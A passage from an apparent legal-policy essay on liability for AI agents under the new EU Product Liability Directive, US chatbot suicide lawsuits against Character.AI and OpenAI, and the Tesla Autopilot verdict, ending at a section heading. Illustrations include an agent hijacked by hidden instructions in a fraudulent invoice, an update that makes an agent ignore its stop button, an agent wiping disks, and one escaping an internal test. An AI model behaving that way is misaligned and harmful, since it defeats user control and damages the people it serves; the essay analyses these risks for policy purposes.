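Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after the product went into circulation. This defense suits a ladder that rusts after it is sold better than an agent that its developer changes every few weeks. The new directive restricts the defense while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control while it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. Its control also extends to components that others add with its consent, but making it technically possible to connect another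 company's tool does not by itself count as consent.

During that time, the manufacturer cannot use the later-defect defense if the defect comes from its software, an update, a connected digital service or a substantial modification. It also loses the defense if the defect is the lack of a necessary safety update. Suppose a developer releases a safe agent in January, an update in March makes it ignore the stop button, and it wipes a customer's disk in April. The developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the January version was safe. The defense would also fail if there had been no March update, but researchers had published a new way to hijack the agent that month and the developer had never sent a patch. If the developer supplied a patch and the owner failed to install it, the developer is not liable for the lack of that patch. That exception rarely helps developers of cloud agents,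 because they install the patches themselves.

The directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by missing updates, but it does not oblige anyone to provide them. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU regulation on the security of digital products, sets out duties to provide security updates, and its *Recital 31* describes the two laws as complementary. Supplying an update does not in itself show that the earlier version was defective.

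A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, and has no way of sending updates, can argue that the product left its control on the day of release. That argument would preserve the later-defect defense, but the developer can no longer patch or stop the agent. By tying liability to control, the directive slightly favors releases that nobody can take back. The effect is probably small for companies that rely on subscription revenue, since they need the connection to their customers anyway.

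Manufacturers also have a defense for undiscoverable defects, known as the development-risk defense. They must prove that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time would not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew. The defense remains available while the product is within the manufacturer's control, but according to the recitals the court considers the state of knowledge throughout that period. A fault that nobody could have found at release therefore stops being undiscoverable once an outside researcher finds it. This rewards developers that follow incidents and published research and act on them.

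It is well known that no test can reveal everything a large neural network will do, and the recital on unexpected behavior suggests that developers should not be able to use this as an excuse. Courts will have to decide how far the defense protects developers from specific surprises.

### Disclosure, presumptions and logs

Much of the evidence about an accident involving an AI agent is on the developer's servers. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant may have to compile what it holds and present it in a form that an outsider can understand. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. Developers have a similar right to evidence from the claimant.

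Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but tells courts to presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement whose purpose is to prevent that kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle.

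Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such defects. In complicated cases where proof is excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court also presumes a defect, or its causal role, if the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and the claimant does not have to explain the AI system's inner workings.

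The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, and when the product is an agent, the best evidence is often a log. If the log shows that the agent displayed the correct list of files, asked for confirmation and received it, the developer has a good defense against the claim of an obvious malfunction. Without the log, the developer can only argue from how the agent normally behaves.

The presumptions also address a problem from the warehouse example, where monitoring became less attractive because it produced the records that victims needed. Presumptions help the victims who have no records. Let t be the share of accidents at a warehouse with only narrow permissions for which victims obtain compensation. The company prefers monitoring, at $25,000 a batch, when

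$8,000 + t × $20,000 > $25,000,

which means when t is above 85%. The presumptions would have to be strong to get that far, but even a modest rise in t makes poor records less profitable.

These rules have a gap when a developer never recorded its agent's actions, because a court can order a defendant to disclose only the evidence it has. The recitals address this only where another law requires a product to keep logs, and the court then presumes that a product without them is defective. Otherwise, the victim has to rely on the presumptions for obvious malfunction or excessive difficulty of proof. Some writers on cybersecurity argue that the threat of lawsuits discourages keeping records at all.

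### An agent that deletes a family's photographs

Two invented cases show which losses the directive covers. In the first, a family subscribes to an agent that maintains the family computer. A parent asks it to free up space, and it deletes 20,000 photographs.

The directive provides compensation for death and personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The photographs are data, so the family has a claim. The directive also drops the old €500 threshold for property damage, as Januschewsky notes, so small claims over broken objects are also possible.

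The family may not get much. It can recover the cost of restoring the files, say €900 for a data-recovery firm. If it has a backup, or the developer restores the files for free, there may be no material loss. If the photographs are permanently lost, their market value is close to zero, and the family can recover money for its distress only where national law allows it. The worst outcome for the family could therefore be among the cheapest for the developer. Still, the rule gives developers a good reason to build in rollback. Having the agent move files to a recoverable folder for thirty days takes little storage and avoids most claims of this kind.

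The answer changes if one parent is a wedding photographer who keeps clients' pictures in the same library. The directive excludes data that people use for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately. It excludes other property only if people use it exclusively for work. If the agent had ruined a laptop used for both editing and homework, the family could claim for the laptop but not for the clients' pictures on it.

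To establish a defect, the family would probably call the deletion an obvious malfunction. The developer would reply that the parent had approved it, and could ask the court to reduce the award because the parent was careless. Suppose the agent is at fault in three of every ten such complaints, but families win six when there are no logs. Reliable logs would then save the developer three awards. If the agent is at fault in eight of ten and families still win six without logs, reliable logs would make the developer pay two more awards. The presumptions therefore encourage mainly developers whose agents behave well to keep good records.

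Few families will go to court over €900, but EU law lets qualifying consumer associations sue on behalf of many people. If the same fault cost 10,000 families €900 each, their claims would total €9 million, enough to pay for a lot of work on a confirmation step.

### An agent that sends away a family's savings

In the second case, a family lets an agent pay its bills. A fraudulent invoice contains hidden instructions, and the agent transfers €30,000 of the family's savings to a criminal. The defect is arguably clearer than in the first case, since a bill-paying agent should withstand a false invoice.

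Yet the directive does not compensate the family for the lost savings. Nobody was injured, no property was damaged, and the bank's data are intact and correctly show that the money is gone. This is a pure economic loss, meaning a financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage, and the recitals exclude such losses when they stand alone. If a parent developed medically recognized depression as a result, the directive could cover therapy and lost wages, but still not the €30,000.

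ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, and notes that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the client. The directive bars sellers from excluding liability for the photographs in their terms of service. It has no such rule for the savings because it creates no liability for them.

The family would have to turn to other laws, which the directive leaves in place. It could sue for breach of contract or negligence, although German negligence law generally does not compensate pure economic loss. EU payment law requires banks to refund unauthorized payments, but the bank may argue that the family authorized the agent. If these claims fail, liability gives the developer no reason to add an obvious control, such as requiring a person to approve any large payment to a new recipient. The directive's failure to cover such losses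 is probably its most important gap for consumer agents, since people will want agents to handle money. The directive also would not cover the lost place in the Australian gym class.

### National laws at the deadline

The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original text used "after 9 December", but the 1985 directive still applied only to products from before 9 December, so neither law would have covered a product launched that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May 2026. An agent released before 9 December 2026 stays under the old rules, where people still dispute whether software is a product. If a later update substantially modifies the agent, the updated version counts as a new product under the new rules.

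Several countries will probably miss the deadline. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that less than four months before it, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany has since finished, with parliament passing the law on 8 October and the government publishing it on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry took comments on a draft until 12 November, but on 4 December Januschewsky could find no government bill in parliament.

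The delays matter because the directive does not apply directly in the member states (law firm Covington, 2025). In a country that is late, a victim generally cannot rely on it against a private company. Judges there must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state.

National laws will still differ after every country has implemented the directive. Finland will continue to exclude the development-risk defense, so developers there will be liable even for defects that nobody could have discovered. Germany keeps the defense, except for products of genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden propose wording that may make the presumption for complicated cases easier to obtain, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive permits this. A developer that sells one version of an agent across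 Europe has some reason to design it for the country with the strictest rules.

### The withdrawn directive and the delayed AI Act

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for negligence claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. Negligence claims can reach deployers as well as developers, and in some countries they cover purely financial losses such as the family's savings. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

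Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new AI liability law in a debate in October 2026. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants it to cover testing and development. The product directive covers that stage poorly, because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. An agent that escapes from an internal test may therefore fall outside the directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) includes an interview with the Socialist member Brando Benifei that also covers the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the many companies behind an AI system. Arba Kokalari, a center-right Swedish member, objected to further regulation and said the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act.

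Her argument would be stronger if the relevant parts of the AI Act were in force. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and to let people oversee and stop them. A new regulation has postponed these duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems in eight areas of use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. Until those dates, an agent without logs or a stop control does not break these rules, so victims cannot use the omission to have a defect presumed. Even afterwards, an agent that tidies photographs or pays household bills will probably not count as high-risk.

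### Expected effects

The Commission's case for the reform was mainly about compensation. It found that it was unclear how the 1985 directive's definitions applied to software and smart devices, that victims struggled to prove complex cases such as those involving AI, and that the rules restricted claims too much. These findings are evidence that victims were going without compensation, but they don't show that compensating them would make manufacturers more careful.

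According to the recitals, the reform should encourage people to adopt AI. Shavell's model seems to predict the opposite, since a strictly liable company uses its agents less. Both could be right, because a customer who overestimates the danger of an agent is more likely to buy it with a right to compensation, while a company that has to pay for accidents will drop some marginal uses. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

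Business groups expect higher costs. The Federation of German Industries (BDI), in an entry in the German parliament's Lobbyregister (2026), argues that the new rules tilt the system against industry and may invite abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to read the rules narrowly and to protect trade secrets better. The German chambers of commerce also expect more litigation, according to DIHK's *Product liability extended*. In their submission to parliament, DIHK's *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), they called for fair procedures for disclosing evidence. The European Justice Forum, a business group in Brussels, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents Germany's states, pointed to the burden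 on manufacturers, especially component makers. The umbrella group for European consumer organizations, by contrast, lists the directive among its success stories in BEUC's *Consumers can claim compensation for harmful products*.

The complaints about disclosure and presumptions suggest that companies take those provisions seriously, although lobbyists have an interest in exaggerating costs. The complaints are weaker evidence about safety, because a company that expects more claims can also buy insurance, raise prices or hire more lawyers.

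No data can exist yet on accidents under the new rules, because they cover only products released from 9 December 2026. The Commission must publish its first evaluation by 9 December 2030, reporting on costs and benefits, comparing the EU with other developed countries and examining whether manufacturers can get insurance. The directive does not require it to find out whether accidents have become rarer.

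## Lawsuits over chatbots in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the European directive, and its courts are deciding case by case whether AI systems are products. The leading cases concern chatbots, which mostly talk to people rather than act in other software. The cases are still relevant to agents because chatbots and agents run on the same kind of model, and the companies restricted their chatbots and monitored them more closely after the lawsuits began.

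### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which users talk to chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using it in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted to the app and withdrew from his ordinary life. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots. In October 2024 Garcia sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

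The defendants argued that the app was not a product, and older cases gave them some support. According to The Dispatch, courts had refused to treat the video game Mortal Kombat and the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons as products in suits over a homicide and a suicide, because the claims arose from the games' ideas. Sharkey describes a similar ruling for the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia whose readers had fallen ill. But in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), which McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) cite, a Florida court allowed a product claim that did not arise from ideas. A pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for making drivers look away from the road to answer it.

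Judge Anne Conway made the same distinction on 21 May 2025, holding that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose "from defects in the Character A.I. app rather than ideas or expressions", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. She reasoned that the chatbots' words may have harmed Sewell, but that only the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible. Her reasoning helps plaintiffs, because a good lawyer can trace almost any harmful sentence to a design choice.

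At that stage a judge has to take the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) did not decide whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death. It also left open whether the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the claims. Conway let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech. In her view, the company had compared its chatbots to video games and social media without explaining why words generated by a language model should count as speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by a free-speech group, calls this analysis cursory. An agent's developer would have more trouble with a free-speech defense, because actions such as cancelling a stranger's booking or wiping a disk hardly express ideas.

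The court also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot's model and supplied computing services without which the app could not have existed, and the court found this enough for her to sue Google as the maker of a component. Google told Reuters that it had not created or managed any part of the app, according to Futurism. If other courts follow the ruling, a company that supplies the model for someone else's agent could be sued along with the agent's builder.

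No higher court reviewed the order before the case ended. FIRE notes that defendants in federal court cannot automatically appeal right away when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. The parties agreed to settle on 7 January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit. The companies also agreed to settle suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The product ruling therefore remains a single trial judge's decision, which other courts may follow or ignore.

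### The wider dispute over what counts as a product

Courts had already split over whether social media platforms are products. A California state court held that they were not, partly because a product is supposed to be static and each user has a different experience. A federal court in the same state looked at features one by one, such as endless feeds and missing limits on screen time, and let claims over many of them proceed. In May 2026, Google made an argument similar to the state court's in a father's lawsuit over his son's suicide, saying that a chatbot's changing outputs are unsuitable for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

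Sharkey thinks courts should ask whether the reasons for product liability apply to software, rather than whether software resembles a physical object. The main reasons are mass production and the risk of widespread harm. ChatGPT easily qualifies as a product because every user starts from the same underlying system. She is less sure about an agent that a developer has fine-tuned on one law firm's past work, which may look more like a service. That exception could matter a great deal for containment, because a custom agent often has deeper access to a customer's files than a general chatbot does. Some of the riskier agents could therefore fall outside product liability law.

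Ramakrishnan points out that product liability covers things a company sells or distributes, so it would not reach an agent that a developer uses only inside its own business, even if every court agreed that AI is a product. Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would classify AI systems as products.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In their *Complaint* (2025), the Raines plead both strict liability and negligence, each for a design defect and for failure to warn. For strict liability, they rely on the consumer-expectations test, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by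 Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer of November 2025. It said that it tests its models before and after release and updates them based on the results. It also alleged that Adam had a history of mental illness, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The testing is a stronger defense to the negligence claims than to the strict liability claims, because a careful company can still sell a defective product. The test records might still help OpenAI argue that no safer design was feasible.

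No verdict is likely soon. In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) grouped twelve suits against OpenAI into one proceeding, with the company's support and over the Raines' opposition. The judge paused the cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. The proceeding has kept growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four more private suits filed in San Francisco on 14 October, which the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join it.

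Newer suits concern more than emotional dependence. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

### Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state claims strict liability as well as negligence, public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public) and deceptive trade practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide and helped mass shooters. It also quotes OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT agent, which promoted it for tasks such as rearranging meetings and booking travel.

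Besides money, Florida asks the court to stop the practices and end the nuisance. A judge who agreed could order particular safeguards, much as a regulator would, whereas a damages award would leave the choice of safeguards to the company. Florida also wants Altman to pay personally, alleging that he chose which features went into ChatGPT. If that claim succeeded, executives at other companies would have a personal reason to ask about safeguards before a launch.

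The complaint opens with material from OpenAI's web page on parental controls, followed by the words "Not so." A company that adds controls after one lawsuit can thus be sued over them in the next if it promises more than they deliver. Eight more states sued on 14 October, and Bernard and Hendrix report that the states' main charge is also that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The complaints mention agents that act against their users' intentions, and Iowa adds a separate count over how OpenAI tests agents. A company can answer a deception claim by improving its safeguards or, at much lower cost, by toning down its advertising. Toning down the advertising does not answer a claim of strict liability or negligence.

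### What the companies changed

Both companies added restrictions and monitoring after families sued them. The table lists the main changes as the companies announced them, along with other pressures they faced around the same time.

| Date | Change | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued | Character.AI announces stricter content limits for minors, better detection of rule-breaking messages, and a notice after an hour's use | National press coverage of Sewell's death |
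| 12 December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate, more restricted model for teenagers and promises parental controls | Texas's attorney general opens an investigation the same day |
| 25 March 2025 | Character.AI offers parents a weekly email on how long a teenager uses the app and which characters they talk to | California's legislature is considering a bill on companion chatbots |
| 26 August to 2 September 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls, starting on the day the Raines sue, and then alerts to parents | 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies about harm to children on 25 August |
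| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches the controls, including quiet hours and alerts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress | The Federal Trade Commission starts an inquiry on 11 September; the Senate holds a hearing on 16 September |
| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains ChatGPT's main model to respond better to signs of distress | California's governor signs the chatbot bill on 13 October |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI finishes removing open-ended chat for under-18s, a step announced on 29 October | Senators propose banning AI companions for minors on 28 October |
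| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages and restricting ChatGPT for likely minors | California's law has applied since 1 January |

OpenAI responded mostly by taking more care over each conversation, whereas Character.AI eventually stopped offering open-ended conversations to minors, which in Shavell's model is a reduction in activity level. The difference may reflect the size of the two businesses, or how hard it is to make a companion chatbot safe for a lonely 14-year-old.

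### How much of this liability explains

Character.AI and OpenAI each announced changes on the day a family sued, but some of the work must have started earlier, because age-specific filters take more than a day to build. By August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Character.AI's app was no longer rated for ages 12 and over. OpenAI introduced break reminders on 4 August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued, and said then that it was working on detecting distress. Liability could still have been a cause of these earlier steps, because companies often know that a lawsuit is coming, and OpenAI could already see that a competitor had lost an important ruling in May.

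Meta offers a rough comparison. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and a senator opened an inquiry. Within weeks, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers, and in October it announced parental controls. Press coverage and political pressure seem to have been enough to prompt these steps, without a prominent suit over a death linked to its chatbots. But Meta was also defending many suits over teenagers' use of social media, so it still had reason to fear liability.

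The companies' explanations are weak evidence of why they changed their products. Character.AI attributed its ban on open-ended chat for minors to news reports and questions from regulators, and did not mention the lawsuits. A defendant has good reason to leave them out. Federal courts do not let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, but California's courts have allowed it in strict liability cases since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). The families suing OpenAI in San Francisco may therefore be able to use the parental controls as evidence that a safer design was feasible. In principle this rule discourages repairs, but the court in *Ault* expected a mass producer to make them anyway, because leaving the product unchanged would lead to many more claims.

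New laws probably explain more of the later changes. California's statute requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. A similar New York law took effect in November 2025. But the lawsuits helped create the political pressure. Adam's father and Garcia testified at the Senate hearing, where Garcia (2025) told senators that tech companies would keep claiming free-speech protection for their chatbots. California's law also lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so it works partly through liability.

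The suits probably hastened the changes and shaped some of them. The alerts to parents closely address the Raines' allegation that OpenAI's software detected Adam's distress but nobody was told. Character.AI's ban owes more to legislators, since it came one day after the Senate proposal. These cases do not isolate the effect of strict liability, because the families also pleaded negligence and no jury had ruled on either claim. The changes are evidence that companies restrict and monitor AI when lawsuits, publicity and new laws arrive together, but they do not show whether a strict liability rule would produce more monitoring than a negligence rule.

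### Defects in design and failures by staff

The plaintiffs in the coordinated suits object to features such as persistent memory, human-like mannerisms and flattery. These are design choices, and a plaintiff can describe a version of ChatGPT without them. The plaintiffs also allege failings that consist partly or wholly of what employees did.

| Alleged failing | What would have to change | Fit with a design-defect claim |
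|---|---|---|
| Flattery, human-like manner, memory of intimate details | The model and the app's settings | Good |
| No reliable check on users' ages | The sign-up process | Good |
| Conversations continue despite repeated signs of self-harm | Software that detects distress and interrupts | Good |
| Too little safety testing before release | The company's development process | Disputed |
| Nobody acts on the messages that software flags | Staffing, training and instructions | Poor |

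Ramakrishnan argues that product law deals badly with the last two rows. Under California's standard jury instruction on design defects, jurors consider the cost and drawbacks of an alternative design, whereas under its negligence instruction they ask how a reasonably careful person would have acted. If an employee ignored an alert, no redesign of the model would have helped, so the design instruction directs jurors to the wrong question. It does the same when the developer never tested for a dangerous tendency, because training produces a model's behavior by automated trial and error rather than by anyone's design.

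Many safeguards combine software and staff. OpenAI's software looks for signs that a teenager is in danger, and a small team reviews what it finds before the company contacts a parent. If the software flags 1,000 conversations a day to catch 50 emergencies, the company needs a much larger team than if it flags 60 to catch the same 50. In a negligence claim, the jury can judge the software and the staffing together, but in a design claim it judges only the software.

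Sharkey replies, in another article that Ramakrishnan quotes, that developers choose how to clean the training data, which settings to use and how to test the model, and that a plaintiff can cite those choices to support a product claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the product framework distorts their importance. Sharkey's reply works well for decisions that affect the finished model. If a developer skipped a test that would have shown that the chatbot would discuss suicide methods, the plaintiff can cite that behavior as the defect and the skipped test as the reason it remained. The reply works less well for a reviewer who closed an alert without reading it, because closing the alert didn't change the product.

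Plaintiffs can address this by pleading negligence too, as the Raines did, but Ramakrishnan warns that the outcome of one claim can affect the other. In one case over a General Motors car, a California court held that if the design was not defective, the company could not have been negligent in designing it. A jury that found no defect in ChatGPT's design might also conclude that OpenAI was not negligent in how it staffed its reviews.

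Product law could also make a developer's liability depend on how its monitor connects to its other models. Ramakrishnan imagines a separate AI model that reviews the output of all the developer's other models and never sends anything back to them. A court would struggle to call this monitor part of the product that customers bought, so only negligence would cover its mistakes. A monitor that can pause a conversation is easier to call a component. This distinction is unfortunate for agents because monitors that can intervene are more useful. It may not matter much in practice, because a plaintiff can argue that an agent without an automatic pause is defective.

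Product law can also fail victims who never used the product, because it developed to protect consumers and courts sometimes ask only what the buyer expected. Ramakrishnan cites a suit against a fertilizer manufacturer by someone injured when a third party turned the fertilizer into a weapon. The suit failed because the fertilizer was no less safe than a farmer would expect. Several chatbot cases involve bystanders. A woman suing over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Agents will harm many more bystanders, like the stranger in the Australian gym case. Negligence law, by contrast, protects anyone the developer could foreseeably hurt.

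OpenAI's defense in the Florida State case also gives companies a reason not to read their users' conversations closely, since a company that does will find it harder to argue that it could not have known. Reading them carries its own legal risk. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that in September 2026 two users brought a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about privacy, because outside contractors review millions of chats without users' consent. A company can reduce that risk by telling users about the reviews or by leaving more of the monitoring to software. Software that pauses an agent without showing its records to a person raises fewer privacy objections, and product law also handles this kind of monitoring best.

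## The Tesla Autopilot verdict: limits on use and monitoring of drivers as product design

No jury has ruled in those chatbot cases, but in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla strictly liable for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance software. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed and distance from other traffic while a driver supervises, much as a person supervises an AI agent. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off unsuitable roads and checked more closely that drivers were paying attention. For an agent, these would be arguments about containment and monitoring.

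### The crash and the verdict

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, toward a T-junction. Autopilot was on and had limited the speed to 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and badly injuring him. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alert about them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

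Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims over manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation before trial (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). That left strict liability claims for defective design and inadequate warnings, with no ordinary negligence claim. The case is therefore better evidence about strict product liability than the chatbot suits.

The jury found that both a defect and McGee's negligence had caused the harm, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). The jury valued the losses at $129 million and assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla, making its share $42.6 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Electrek reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

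Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The table shows what Tesla would pay under the main outcomes it has asked for.

| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
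| Florida's cap applies, at three times Tesla's share of the compensation | $42.6 million | $127.8 million | $170.4 million |
| Punitive damages may not exceed Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.2 million |
| No punitive damages, and lower compensation | $23 million | $0 | $23 million |
| Tesla is not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Under Florida law, Tesla owes only its share of the compensation. A manufacturer that expects to pay a third of each loss will adopt a precaution only if it costs less than a third of the harm it prevents. The new European directive would have made Tesla liable to the victims for the whole loss.

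In this case the punitive damages more than made up the difference, bringing the total to nearly twice the victims' losses. That multiple would make Tesla bear roughly the full cost of such crashes if it escaped liability in almost half of them, but nobody knows the actual proportion. To win punitive damages in Florida, a plaintiff must prove intentional misconduct or gross negligence by clear and convincing evidence. More than four fifths of the money therefore depended on a finding of serious fault, even though the underlying liability was strict. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify the punitive damages.

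### A limit that Tesla wrote down but did not enforce

Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was only for highways and limited-access roads. The software still let McGee use it on Card Sound Road, which has cross traffic, pedestrians and vehicles stopped at its edge. Two experts for the plaintiffs, the forensic engineer Alan Moore and the autonomous-systems specialist Mary Cummings, said the design was defective because Tesla could have restricted Autosteer to its operational design domain, the conditions it was built for, and chose not to.

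They had good evidence that restricting Autopilot to suitable roads was feasible. The car's navigation system could identify the type of road, and Autopilot already used a lower speed limit on roads like this one. Autosteer also would not run with a door open or a seatbelt unfastened. General Motors confined its Super Cruise system to suitable highways. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot impose rules, had recommended such limits to six carmakers after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, and Tesla had not replied.

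Tesla (2025) argued in its motion for a new trial that more than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019 and only one, a Cadillac, had a geofence (a software limit on where the system works). The Cadillac also let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so Tesla considered it a different kind of product. Tesla added that a geofence would deprive drivers of a safety feature on roads outside it and slow the collection of data for improvements. Judge Bloom had let the jury hear the experts because following industry practice is evidence that a product is safe, but not proof.

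A developer would be in a similar position if its documentation said that an agent was unsuitable for live customer databases, but the agent accepted the password to one. The documentation would show that the developer knew about the limit, and a plaintiff could ask why the software didn't enforce it. Deleting the warning would not help much, because users could then complain that the developer hadn't warned them.

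### Twenty-three lockouts in three months

Autopilot checked a driver's attention by measuring the force of their hands on the steering wheel. If the driver ignored several warnings, it shut off for the rest of the trip, which Tesla calls a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, or about one per commute. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. The reset took him 2.5 minutes on average. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from a second.

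Tesla recorded all of this but did not significantly restrict McGee's use of the system. Moore argued that a one-week suspension would either have taken Autopilot away from McGee before the crash or frightened him into paying attention. Tesla objected that the strikeouts would have fallen on different days if suspensions had been longer, so nobody could know whether he would have been locked out that night. Judge Bloom called this objection persuasive but left the question to the jury. She also observed that Tesla had since introduced one-week suspensions, which made it hard for the company to deny that they affect behavior.

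Cummings criticized the sensor itself. McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, so the car registered him as attentive while he was looking at the floor. A camera pointed at his face would probably have tracked his attention better. Tesla replied that only four cars had used such a camera at the time.

Autopilot monitored the human supervisor, whereas most monitoring of AI agents tracks the agent. The closest parallel is therefore the step where a user approves the agent's actions. A user who approves 200 actions in a minute is like a driver who touches the wheel without looking at the road, and software can detect such rapid approvals as easily as it detects idle hands. An agent that pauses after suspicious behavior but resumes when the user opens a new session has the same weakness as McGee's 2.5-minute reset. Failing to detect rapid approvals and letting a new session lift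 a pause can both be design defects, so they fit into product law more easily than a reviewer's failure to act on an alert.

### The argument that the driver was at fault

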